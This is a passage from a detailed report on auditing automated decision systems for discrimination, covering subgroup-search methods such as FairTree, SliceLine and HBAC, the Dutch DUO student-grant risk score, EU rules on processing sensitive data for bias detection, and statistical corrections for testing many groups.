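| 500 | None | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | None | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 17.4% | 13.8% |

The fluctuation test rarely raised a false alarm and was far better than the other two methods at finding real shifts. Part of its advantage probably comes from using the direction of each error, while the other methods received squared errors, which don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. A shift of 0.2 is 40% of the standard deviation of the errors in this simulation, but it raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29, a small change compared with the spread of squared errors.

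SliceLine's results depend heavily on its settings. At a weight of 0.6, the default in the software Debelak used, it flagged nothing in any of these simulations. This is because the scoring formula at that weight requires a group with half the people to have an average error 67% above the overall average, and even the largest simulated shift, 0.4, would raise the group's error only about 24% above it. The false alarms at 0.9 are also partly due to Debelak's choice of a minimum group size of 10, when Sagadeeva and Boehm's rule would have required at least 32 people. Still, SliceLine has no significance test, and its designers thought that large minimum sizes and manual inspection would make false discoveries unlikely.

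In another simulation, the model's errors changed at age 15 among people aged 13 to 18. The fluctuation test identified age in every dataset. SliceLine, which received age in four equal bands, identified it in 2%. One band ran from about 14¼ to 15½, so it included people on both sides of the change. Banding also distorted the result on the Adult data, where Debelak added a constant error to a model's predictions for everyone under 25. With ages grouped by decade, FairTree put the boundary at 35.

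FairTree is less reliable for small groups. When the shift was 0.25, the fluctuation test detected it 31.5% of the time if the affected group was 50 of 500 people and 90.8% of the time if the group was 100. It also identified bias and variance less reliably when both were present, classifying 80% of those cases correctly.

None of the simulations included a balanced pattern like the one in the two-by-two table. In the simulation that combined attributes, the model penalized only boys who wrote on a particular topic. The fluctuation test detected this every time, but boys also had lower marks than girls overall, so the first split was easy to find. Because FairTree grows a single greedy tree, it would usually miss a disparity that disappeared when each attribute was examined separately. FairTree also needs true outcomes, so a lender could not use it to examine applicants it had refused.

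### Associations and missing columns

Von Zahn and colleagues say that ALD finds associations, not causes, which is one reason they want experts to inspect its output as hypotheses. One of Debelak's simulations shows how a search can point to the wrong characteristic. In it, a grading program penalized one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The fluctuation test flagged a disparity in every dataset but correctly identified the topic as the source in only 66% of them. An auditor could easily have reported discrimination by gender. The program did grade boys and girls differently, but removing gender from the model would not have fixed that.

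A search also cannot fill gaps in the data. The Department for Work and Pensions could have used ALD to examine combinations of age and nationality in its data on benefit advances, but not to test race, because too few claimants had stated their race.

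## The case for searching without demographic data

Many organisations in the European Union have even less data on race than the Department for Work and Pensions. They never ask about it, because privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation in The Hague, argues that auditors can still look for discrimination if they group people by the characteristics the log does record, find the group the system treats worst, and ask experts whether that treatment is unfair.

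Searching without demographic data relies on proxies, recorded characteristics that correlate with a protected attribute. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, cite a 2012 case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that Spanish pension rules indirectly discriminated against women. The rules put part-time workers at a disadvantage, and more than 80% of part-time workers were women. A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, without being an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An auditor who didn't know anyone's sex could have found the disadvantage for part-time workers in the pension records, then learned from national statistics that most of them were women.

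Algorithm Audit also hopes to find groups that no law mentions. *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, points out that people have trouble spotting unfair treatment of groups defined by a mixture of many characteristics. According to the entry, experts then have to weigh any gap the tool finds against the law and the social context, and Algorithm Audit publishes their reasoning so that others can dispute it.

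Algorithm Audit's *Detecting higher-dimensional forms of proxy bias*, the software's documentation, describes one such review. The tool had found that a disinformation classifier treated groups of cases differently. Four academics and two civil society organisations judged the risk of proxy discrimination to be low and thought the differences could be justified under certain conditions. The documentation gives no figures on ethnicity or religion that readers could use to check this judgement.

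### How Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering works

The tool uses Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (HBAC), an algorithm that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021 for finding groups of users whom recommendation systems treat badly. HBAC needs a table of people's characteristics and one number per person that records how the system treated them. Holstege and colleagues call this number the bias metric. In an audit of a fraud detector, it could be 1 for each person the detector flagged and 0 for everyone else.

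HBAC starts with everybody in one cluster and splits it in two. It then picks the cluster in which the metric has the highest standard deviation and tries to split that one. It accepts a split only if both new clusters reach a minimum size. Otherwise, it leaves the cluster whole and does not try to split it again. The algorithm stops when it has tried every cluster or reached a set number of rounds.

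Suppose a fraud detector flags 20% of 10,000 people, and the minimum cluster size is 1,000. The first split produces a cluster of 6,000 people with 10% flagged and a cluster of 4,000 with 35% flagged. For a yes-or-no metric, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share flagged, so the clusters have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.48. HBAC therefore splits the second cluster, say into 2,500 people with 20% flagged and 1,500 with 60% flagged. The cluster of 1,500 now has the highest standard deviation, at 0.49, but any split would leave one part with fewer than 1,000 people. HBAC leaves it whole and moves on to the cluster of 2,500.

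The standard deviation is highest when a system flags half of a cluster. HBAC would therefore try to split a cluster with 50% flagged before one with 95% flagged, although the second is worse off. This order is reasonable because a cluster with mixed decisions is more likely to contain two groups that the system treats differently.

HBAC uses the metric to choose which cluster to split, but it sets the boundary with a standard clustering method that groups similar people together and ignores how the system treated them. The published procedure requires one of the two new clusters to have an average metric at least as high as the old cluster's, but every split meets this condition because the old average is a weighted average of the two new ones. HBAC would therefore accept a split in which the system had flagged the same share of people in both new clusters.

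HBAC is thus only partly protected against the problem that Tramèr and colleagues raised, that clusters formed without a measure of discrimination may miss important effects. If a system disadvantages people over 60, but the people in the data divide more naturally at 45, HBAC may put the boundary at 45. A tree like the ones in ALD would search for the age at which the decisions change. However, HBAC can split people on a characteristic that does not predict the decisions, so the two-by-two table of race and gender is less of an obstacle. Given those two columns and a small enough minimum cluster size, it should eventually separate the four cells.

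HBAC's results are also harder to read than a tree's. A tree returns a rule such as "aged 55 or over and female", while HBAC returns a list of members, so the auditor has to describe the group by how its members differ on average from everyone else.

### What Holstege and colleagues changed

The original algorithm used k-means, which represents each cluster by the average of its members' characteristics and assigns each person to the nearest average. Averages make little sense for categories such as type of education. Holstege and colleagues added k-modes, which represents a cluster by the most common value of each characteristic and measures distance by counting the characteristics on which a person differs from those values. If the centre of a cluster is "vocational education, aged 19 or 20, living 2 to 5 km from parents", a student who matches on education and age but lives 8 km from their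 parents has a distance of 1.

Counting differences in this way ignores the order of the categories. A student who lives 8 km from their parents is as far from this centre as one who lives 300 km away, if their other two characteristics match.

The second change lets the auditor assign new people to the existing cluster with the nearest centre. The auditor can then form the clusters on one part of the data and measure the disparity on another. Holstege and colleagues added this test too, with a correction for the number of clusters. The software is free, and people who cannot program can use it through a web page. According to the documentation, lower numbers mean worse treatment, so a user who enters 1 for each flagged person would see the best-treated cluster presented as the worst.

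### The Dutch student-grant score

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could claim a grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. People had written the rules by hand, without machine learning. The score depended on the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's address and the parents' address:

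score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Points for age and distance ran from 5 to 120, with the most for the youngest students living nearest to their parents. The adjustment added up to 30 points for some older students who had registered as living away from home years earlier. DUO counted a score of 60 or more as high risk. For students aged 19 or 20 with no adjustment, the scores included these:

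| Distance from parents | Lower vocational | Higher vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 132 | 121 | 110 | 88 |
| 1 to 2 km | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 5 to 10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10 to 20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| More than 50 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

At 5 to 10 km, a university student was the only one of the four not labeled high-risk. Beyond 10 km, hardly anyone could reach 60 points.

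DUO scored more than 350,000 students. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), DUO had no proper justification for scoring some students higher and never evaluated how well the algorithm worked. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that this breached the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The score used no data on ethnicity, and its effect on students with a migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years. When suspicions arose, DUO had no figures to test them. According to Ad Valvas, an Amsterdam university's news site, the evidence at first consisted of surnames and assessments. Algorithm Audit investigated in 2023. By the lead researcher's own account (Holstege, in *Policy work*), the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on the basis of Algorithm Audit's first report,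 before the national statistics office supplied data on migration background. When the data arrived, Dijkgraaf told parliament that they suggested the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". The government set aside EUR 61 million for compensation.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) concludes that the system discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race. A Dutch state commission has advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling altogether and instead check everyone or a random selection of people, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

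### The three clusters

Holstege and colleagues used DUO's records to test whether HBAC would have pointed to the same problem without data on migration background. They worked mainly with the records for 2014, the last year in which students in all four types of education could receive the grant. The 2014 analysis covered 214,599 students, after they excluded 34,050 whom DUO had not been able to score, for example because it did not know how far away their parents lived.

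The researchers clustered students by education, age band and distance band, and the metric was whether a student received a high-risk score. They could not use true outcomes to check whether students with high scores misused the grant more often, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students. They formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the rest.

HBAC returned three clusters:

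| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European migration background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, usually living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Mostly students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often in vocational education and living near their parents |

A student counts as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. DUO did not hold this information, so the fourth column relies on figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. For each combination of education, age and distance, the office calculated the share of students with such a background. Holstege and colleagues then averaged these shares within each cluster, weighted by the number of students. If a cluster had 600 students in a combination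 with a share of 50% and 400 in a combination with a share of 20%, its estimate would be 38%. HBAC always put students with the same combination in the same cluster, so rounding should be the main source of error in these estimates.

The results for 2019 were similar. By then, students in higher professional education and at university received the grant only if they had started before the rules changed. HBAC found two clusters among 38,976 students. In one, the score rated 46% of students high risk, and an estimated 36% of the cluster had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

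### What the audit establishes about the method

HBAC was almost certain to find clusters with different scores because it grouped students by education, age and distance, and the score was calculated from the same three characteristics. Any division that put most university students who lived far from home on one side would have produced a large gap. Anybody with DUO's scoring table could also have seen, without running an algorithm, that it gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents.

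Neither the table nor the clusters could show that these students were much more likely to have a migration background; only the outside statistics could. HBAC would have returned the same three clusters, with 3%, 19% and 50% rated high risk, even if every combination of education, age and distance had included the same share of students with a non-European background. In that case, the score would have had hardly any effect on the disparity by background.

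Those statistics also made the clusters unnecessary, because an auditor can combine them with DUO's records to estimate the high-risk rate for each background directly. The records give the number of students rated high risk in each of the 160 combinations, and Statistics Netherlands gave the share with a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues present the comparison as a validation of the clustering method and say that clustering does not replace an audit with demographic data.

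The gap between clusters is also a poor guide to the size of the disparity by background. In the data reserved for testing, the score rated 49% of cluster 3 high risk, against 14% of everyone else, a difference of 35 points. If the score rated students with and without a non-European background high risk equally often within each cluster, the published figures would imply overall rates of about 28% and 18%, a gap of 10 points. The true gap could be larger, since the two groups may also have had different scores within a cluster.

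By the same arithmetic, only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in cluster 3. About half were in cluster 2, which was so much larger than cluster 3 that it also contained more of the high-risk students. An expert panel that looked only at the worst-treated cluster would have missed most of the people affected.

The score penalised students in vocational education and students who lived near their parents, and both groups were more likely to have a non-European background. It also penalised younger students, who were generally less likely to have such a background, so the age factor on its own would probably have reduced the disparity. However, students with a non-European background were strongly over-represented among those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents. Students aged 25 to 50, whom the score favoured on age, were over-represented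 in Cluster 3. A panel reading that cluster's description could easily have misjudged the effect of age.

The largest disparities arose after students had been scored. DUO's investigators looked through students' details, including their social media, and chose whom to visit at home. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that they chose students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students with a low risk score, the ratio was 1.8. An audit of the score cannot detect discrimination by the people who use it. HBAC could have used home visits as the metric, but if the investigators had reacted to surnames or photographs, the three recorded characteristics would have only partly captured this.

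The minimum cluster size also restricts which groups the search can find. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students for 2014 and kept the one that separated the clusters best. A badly treated group of 3,000 students could have appeared only as part of a larger cluster.

A harder test of HBAC would use characteristics that the audited system does not use, such as family size or region, or would examine a system whose inputs the auditor does not know. It would also compare HBAC with a simpler method, such as dividing students by type of education. The student-grant audit had the rare advantage of many real records and a disparity that researchers had already confirmed. But because the researchers knew the answer beforehand, the audit provides little evidence about how often HBAC would lead an auditor to an unknown case of discrimination.

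The tool might still be useful for prompting questions about demographic groups. A Dutch panel that learned that half of one cluster was high risk, and that its members were mostly vocational students living near their parents, might well have asked about migration background and then requested the statistics. DUO apparently did not ask about it for a decade. However, the audit did not test whether a panel would ask, because it used the official statistics instead of a panel.

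### Whether the sensitive data are really out of reach

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Some special categories, such as political opinions and trade union membership, are not grounds of discrimination under the EU's non-discrimination directives. Holstege and colleagues note that age and sex are not special categories, so Article 9 does not prevent an auditor from testing either. The argument for searching without demographic data therefore applies to protected attributes such as ethnic origin and religion, but not to age or sex.

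The student-grant case also had a solution that did not require DUO to record anyone's origin. Statistics Netherlands, a state body, already held data that DUO could not access on where students and their parents were born. It matched these with DUO's records in a secure environment and released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, with no results for groups of fewer than ten people. A private lender might find it harder to get such help, and many countries have no comparable register of migration background.

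The law has meanwhile become more permissive. The AI Act of 2024 let the providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, and high-risk systems include many of those that affect access to jobs, education, credit and public benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it. It now covers three more kinds of organisation:

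- deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, such as employers and public authorities
- providers of all other AI systems and models
- deployers of those other systems and models

The preamble explains that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list. Its example is a tool that scores people's applications for public permits or licences. The preamble calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. An organisation that relies on this ground does not need people's consent.

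### The strict-necessity test and the safeguards

Article 4a permits the processing only "exceptionally" and only as far as it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For the three added kinds of organisation, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Every organisation has to meet six conditions:

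- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation protects the data with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
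- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

According to Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's original proposal required only that the processing be "necessary", and the EU's data protection authorities insisted on "strict necessity". The authorities had accepted that some work on bias may need sensitive data. The final text adopted the stricter wording.

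In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum objects that organisations will often decide for themselves when they need the data, how much they need and whether they have kept to the limits. It adds that a ban on reuse is not enough if nobody checks. Information about disability usually counts as health data, so a law meant to protect disabled people from biased systems could let many more organisations process details of their health without asking them. The Forum also notes that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted the law to exclude children's data.

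EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine rights organisations, argues that Article 4a may make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It calls pseudonymisation weak protection, because AI tools can re-identify people in detailed data. It also warns of an oversight gap, because systems outside the high-risk category do not have to meet most of the AI Act's other requirements.

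These critics object to misuse of the data, and do not claim that auditors can measure ethnic or disability discrimination just as well without it. The European Disability Forum says that organisations must identify and correct bias, and proposes stronger duties on developers and users. But a duty to test for bias against disabled people is hard to fulfil without knowing who is disabled.

### Permission now, duties later

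The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which include examining data for bias and would have given providers the strongest reason to use this permission. For systems in areas such as recruitment, lending and benefits, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

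Systems on the market before those dates generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. EDRi points out that this gives companies a reason to release products early. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to make them comply.

Article 4a also states that its extension to other systems and to deployers creates no obligation to look for bias. A company outside the high-risk rules may collect data on ethnicity to audit its software if it meets the conditions, but the article does not require an audit.

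Article 4a may well not have helped DUO anyway. Under the AI Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. DUO's score was a table of points that officials could have applied with a calculator. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the 2026 regulation lists expert systems among the technologies that AI systems may use. But some of the simplest scoring systems may fall outside the new permission, even though they can discriminate on the same scale as complex ones.

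### Whether the tool weakens the case for collecting the data

The first of the six conditions allows an organisation to process data on ethnicity only if other data cannot do the job effectively. This creates a difficulty for Algorithm Audit's approach. Algorithm Audit offers a free tool that it advertises as needing no data on protected attributes. Someone who objects to the collection of ethnic data could therefore argue that it is not strictly necessary, because the organisation could have run the tool instead. A company that would prefer not to know how its system treats ethnic minorities could use the same argument to defend not collecting the data. No source discussed here makes this argument, which is an inference from the wording of the law.

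The student-grant audit is good evidence against that argument. The condition refers to doing the job "effectively", and an auditor could not tell from the clusters alone whether the score disadvantaged students with a migration background, or by how much. An organisation could cite the audit in its records to explain why clustering was not enough.

The figures from Statistics Netherlands are a stronger challenge to a claim of strict necessity. They were totals for groups of students, so the auditors could answer the question without knowing any individual's background. An organisation that can get such totals from a statistics office may struggle to explain why it has to hold sensitive data on named people, though the claim is much easier to defend where no office can provide them.

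An auditor could also cluster people using the recorded characteristics first. The organisation would then request sensitive data only for a sample of people in the clusters with the largest gaps and a comparison sample from the rest. This would limit how much sensitive data it collected and help to show why the data was needed. It would miss any discrimination that the recorded characteristics do not reflect, such as in the investigators' choices among students with low scores, unless the comparison sample was large enough to detect it.

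For outside auditors, the fourth condition may matter more than the first. Article 4a authorises providers and deployers but forbids them to give other parties access to the data. Read literally, this would keep the sensitive data from an independent organisation such as Algorithm Audit, even when the company being audited holds them lawfully. The outside auditor would have to rely on the company's own calculations, on totals from a statistics office, or on a search of the remaining columns.

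## Whether the groups found are real or due to chance

A search will always find something, because some groups in any large log will look badly treated by chance. Defenders of fixed lists raise this as an objection, and defenders of searches correctly reply that statistical methods can control the problem. In Debelak's simulations, SliceLine at its more sensitive setting often raised false alarms in small data sets, while FairTree's fluctuation test, which corrects for the number of characteristics it examines, rarely did.

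If an auditor tests 1,000 groups that a system treats exactly like everyone else, about 50 of them will look unfair at the 5% significance level. If each group has 100 people and the selection rate is near 50%, a group's measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A single test flags a gap of at least 1.96 standard deviations, or 9.8 points. The Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests lowers the significance level to 0.005%, which raises the required gap to 4.06 standard deviations, or 20.3 points.

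| People in the group | Gap needed in a single test | Gap needed after correcting for 1,000 tests | True gap that the corrected test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 20.3 points | 24.5 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 10.1 points | 12.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 6.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

(These figures assume that there are enough people outside the group to measure their rate precisely.)

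The correction doubles the required gap in every row, but the doubling matters much more for small groups. Few auditors would mind missing a gap of 1.5 points in a group of 10,000. But if a system selects 50% of applicants overall and only 35% of a group of 100, a single planned test would detect the gap about 85% of the time, and the corrected test about 14% of the time. The correction protects the audited company from false accusations, but it also leaves more real gaps undetected, which mostly harms people in small groups.

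### What the corrections guarantee

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit. If none of the 1,000 groups has a disparity, the audit has at least a 95% chance of flagging none of them, however much the groups overlap.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the share of flagged groups that are false alarms, averaged over many audits. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, set out the steps. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the k-th smallest of m p-values is

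k / m × 5%

The auditor finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

With 1,000 groups, the limit is 0.005% for the smallest p-value, 0.15% for the thirtieth smallest and 0.5% for the hundredth. If 30 groups qualify together, a gap of about 16 percentage points is enough for a group of 100 people, instead of 20. But if only one group is treated badly, it will usually have to meet the first limit, which is the same as Bonferroni's, so the procedure does little to help detect the disparity if that group is small.

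The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. It holds when no two groups share a member. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that in large samples it also holds for overlapping groups if the metric is a yes-or-no outcome, such as selected or rejected, and the auditor knows the benchmark rate in advance. They expect the guarantee to hold more widely. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, works for any pattern of overlap, but with 1,000 tests it divides every limit by about 7.5.

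An auditor who wants both a fixed list and a search can divide the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm between them. Suppose ten named groups share 4% and 1,000 searched groups share the remaining 1%. With 100 people in each group, a named group would need a gap of about 14 points to be flagged, and a searched group about 22. The chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%, and the searched groups need a gap only 2 points larger than if they had the whole 5%.

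### Why a group looks worse in the data that suggested it

Return to the 1,000 groups of 100 people, and suppose that they don't overlap and that every group's true selection rate is 50%. The lowest of 1,000 such measurements falls, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the true rate:

50% − 3.24 × 5 points ≈ 34%

An auditor who picked out this group and tested it alone on the same data would find a gap of 16 points and a chi-squared statistic of about 10.5, far above the usual threshold. But the group's expected rate in new data would be 50% again.

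Real disparities that pass a significance threshold also tend to look larger than they are. A group with a true gap of 15 points passes the Bonferroni threshold of 20.3 points only when chance exaggerates the gap, and its measured gap when it passes averages about 23 points. Correcting for the number of tests reduces false alarms but does not make the reported size accurate.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they search a drug trial for patients whom the treatment harms. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls it the winner's curse of subgroup search and warns that ordinary confidence intervals for a group found this way contain the true effect less often than they should.

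Sample splitting uses one part of the log to find groups and another to test them, as ALD does. The second part played no role in choosing the group, so an ordinary test on it is valid. The gap measured in the second part is also unbiased, provided the auditor reports it whether or not it is significant. Splitting is especially useful when a search draws its own boundaries, because the auditor has to correct only for the groups the search proposes.

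Searching one half of the log and testing on the other leaves a smaller sample at each stage. Suppose a group of 100 has a true gap of 15 points and the other 999 groups have none. If the auditor keeps the three groups with the lowest rates in the first half, this group has about a 25% chance of being among them. If it is kept, it has about a 39% chance of passing a corrected test on the second half. Its overall chance of detection is therefore about 10%, slightly lower than if the auditor tested all 1,000 groups on the full log.

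Some tools split the data further. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, present a search for groups in which a model is bad at ranking people by risk. In their experiments they divided each data set into four equal parts, to train the model, find groups, test them and evaluate the results. A group of 100 would have only about 25 members in the part used for testing. For a selection rate near 50%, even a single uncorrected test would then need a gap of about 20 points. (An auditor examining an existing system wouldn't need the training part.)

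Statisticians have tried to avoid this loss. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compares methods that estimate effects from a separate sample of 500 people with methods that reuse the data in which they found the groups. Reusing the data worked poorly unless the method deliberately shrank its estimates, but one Bayesian model that did this performed well. Others split the data repeatedly and combine the results. According to *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), each split may produce different groups, so it can be unclear which group the combined result describes.

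### The simulations for the Dutch clustering tool

Holstege and colleagues ran simulations to justify the tests they added to HBAC, the clustering algorithm used on the Dutch student grants. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 people in five equal groups. In one version, the bias metric had the same average in every group. In the other, the average rose in equal steps from −1 in the first group to 1 in the last, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

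When there was no real difference, HBAC's clusters still differed substantially in the data used to form them, but not in data held back for testing. HBAC doesn't use the metric when it draws a boundary, so the false differences may come mainly from picking out the most extreme clusters afterwards. If five clusters of 200 people had the same true average, the lowest would be about 0.1 below the rest by chance. When the groups did differ, the difference usually appeared in the held-back data too, though slightly less often.

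Splitting the data did not control false alarms by itself, because the auditor still tested several clusters. Without a correction, well over 5% of simulations had at least one false alarm. For five independent tests, each at the 5% level, the figure would be 23%. With a Bonferroni correction, no more than 5% of simulations had a false alarm, but the tests also detected fewer real differences.

Another simulation by Holstege and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a model to predict an outcome unrelated to people's characteristics, then compared its average predictions between clusters. An ordinary t-test often found significant differences, which they treat as false alarms. They suggest using a permutation test instead, which shuffles the outcomes many times to see how large the differences become when there is nothing to predict. This test seldom flagged the model.

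But the model did give different predictions to people in different clusters, without good reason. For an audit of statistical parity, the t-test correctly flagged this, and the permutation test would pass a model that had learned from noise. Holstege and colleagues accept that the choice of test depends on what the user wants to detect. They also note that their simulated data were simple, and that results might differ for data with few people and many characteristics.

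### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès offer a way to examine many groups without splitting the log. It lets an auditor bound the size of the disparity in every group of a chosen kind. The bounds all hold at once, so the auditor can look at the results before deciding which groups to discuss.

The method uses the bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by resampling the data:

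1. Measure the gap in every group.
2. Draw rows at random from the log, allowing repeats, until the new log is as long as the original.
3. Measure every gap again, and record the largest change in any group, after scaling the changes to allow for group size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value t that the largest change stays below in 95% of the resamples.
5. Use t to calculate a margin of error for each group.

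The lower limit for a group is then

measured gap − t × s / (group's share of the log)²

where s is the scaling factor from step 3. Since t allows for the largest error in any group, the limits hold for all groups simultaneously. The method also benefits from overlap. The errors for "women over 60" and "women over 61" are nearly identical, and the bootstrap takes this into account, whereas Bonferroni charges for them as two separate tests.

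In large samples, the probability that every limit is correct approaches exactly 95%. This holds even for an infinite collection of groups, such as all possible age ranges, if the rules defining the groups are not too complex. Specifically, the rules must have a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many ways they can divide up a set of people. Ranges and linear threshold rules meet this condition, but a collection containing every possible set of people would not.

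The limits cover infinitely many groups but may be too wide to be useful for small ones. In the simplest version, s is the same for every group, so a group with 10% of the log has a margin 100 times as wide as the whole population's. Cherian and Candès therefore recommend a version in which that group's margin is only about three times as wide. For groups below a size that the auditor chooses, which was 1% of the log in their experiments, halving the group still makes the margin four times as wide.

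Their first demonstration examined a model that predicts a range of values for each case, intended to contain the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 simulated cases, they checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of one characteristic, which ran from 0 to 5. They concluded with 95% confidence that the predicted ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

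The guarantee is less reliable in small samples. In another simulation, all the limits should have held in 90% of trials, but they did so in 84% of trials with 100 people, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. Larger samples also made it easier to confirm good performance. Of the intervals in which the model's error was below a set level, the recommended version confirmed 15% with 100 people and 74% with 1,600, while the simplest version confirmed 4% and 38%.

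Cherian and Candès also used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the records of 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS. They tested combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates more than 5 points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African American defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones.

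They then looked for groups in which a high-risk label was less often correct. The procedure flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so these may be three descriptions of one disparity. Such overlap can make a list of flags look more reliable than it is. If a list has 27 versions of one real disparity and 3 unrelated false alarms, only 10% of its flags are false, but three of its four distinct findings are wrong.

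Tang, Xie and colleagues proposed replacing the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, which measures how much an auditor would have to reweight the observed people for the data to show a given gap. In their simulations, the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps 94–95% of the time in most cases, compared with 89–93% for the bootstrap. They tested at most ten non-overlapping groups, so the results don't show that the method would work as well in a search of thousands.

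### Formal findings and early warnings

In a large dataset, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. In the Dutch data held back for testing, DUO's score classified 18.9% of students in cluster 2 as high risk, compared with 20.8% of other students. The difference is only about 2 percentage points, but chance would produce one that large less than twice in a million tries.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose that the auditor first set a tolerance and then test whether the gap exceeds it. They distinguish a regulator making a formal finding, who needs to avoid false accusations, from someone looking for early signs of trouble, who may prefer extra false alarms to missed disparities. They argue that one threshold cannot easily serve both aims, so they design separate tests.

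The paper's test for formal findings has a 5% false-alarm rate when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, and in large samples the rate approaches zero for smaller gaps. With the paper's settings, the most sensitive screening test has a 12.6% false-alarm rate at the tolerance. If the true gap exceeds the tolerance by two standard errors, the formal test detects it 64% of the time and the screening test 74% of the time, according to the paper's formulas.

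Distinguishing the aims is sensible, but the new screening test seems unnecessary. An ordinary one-sided test with its false-alarm rate also set at 12.6% would detect the same gap 80% of the time in large samples. It would rarely flag a system well within the tolerance, whereas the screening test flags about 5% of such systems no matter how fair they are.

### When an audit finds nothing

The certification procedure in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* returns "Model fairness certified" whenever the test finds no significant disparity. That conclusion is unsafe, as the earlier example of the lender with 50 applicants shows. The lender approved 6 of 20 younger people and 15 of 30 older ones. This gap of 20 points was not significant, so the procedure would certify the lender as fair. Yet a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 47 points against younger applicants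 to 7 points in their favour. Under this rule, a company could improve its chance of a certificate by supplying less data.

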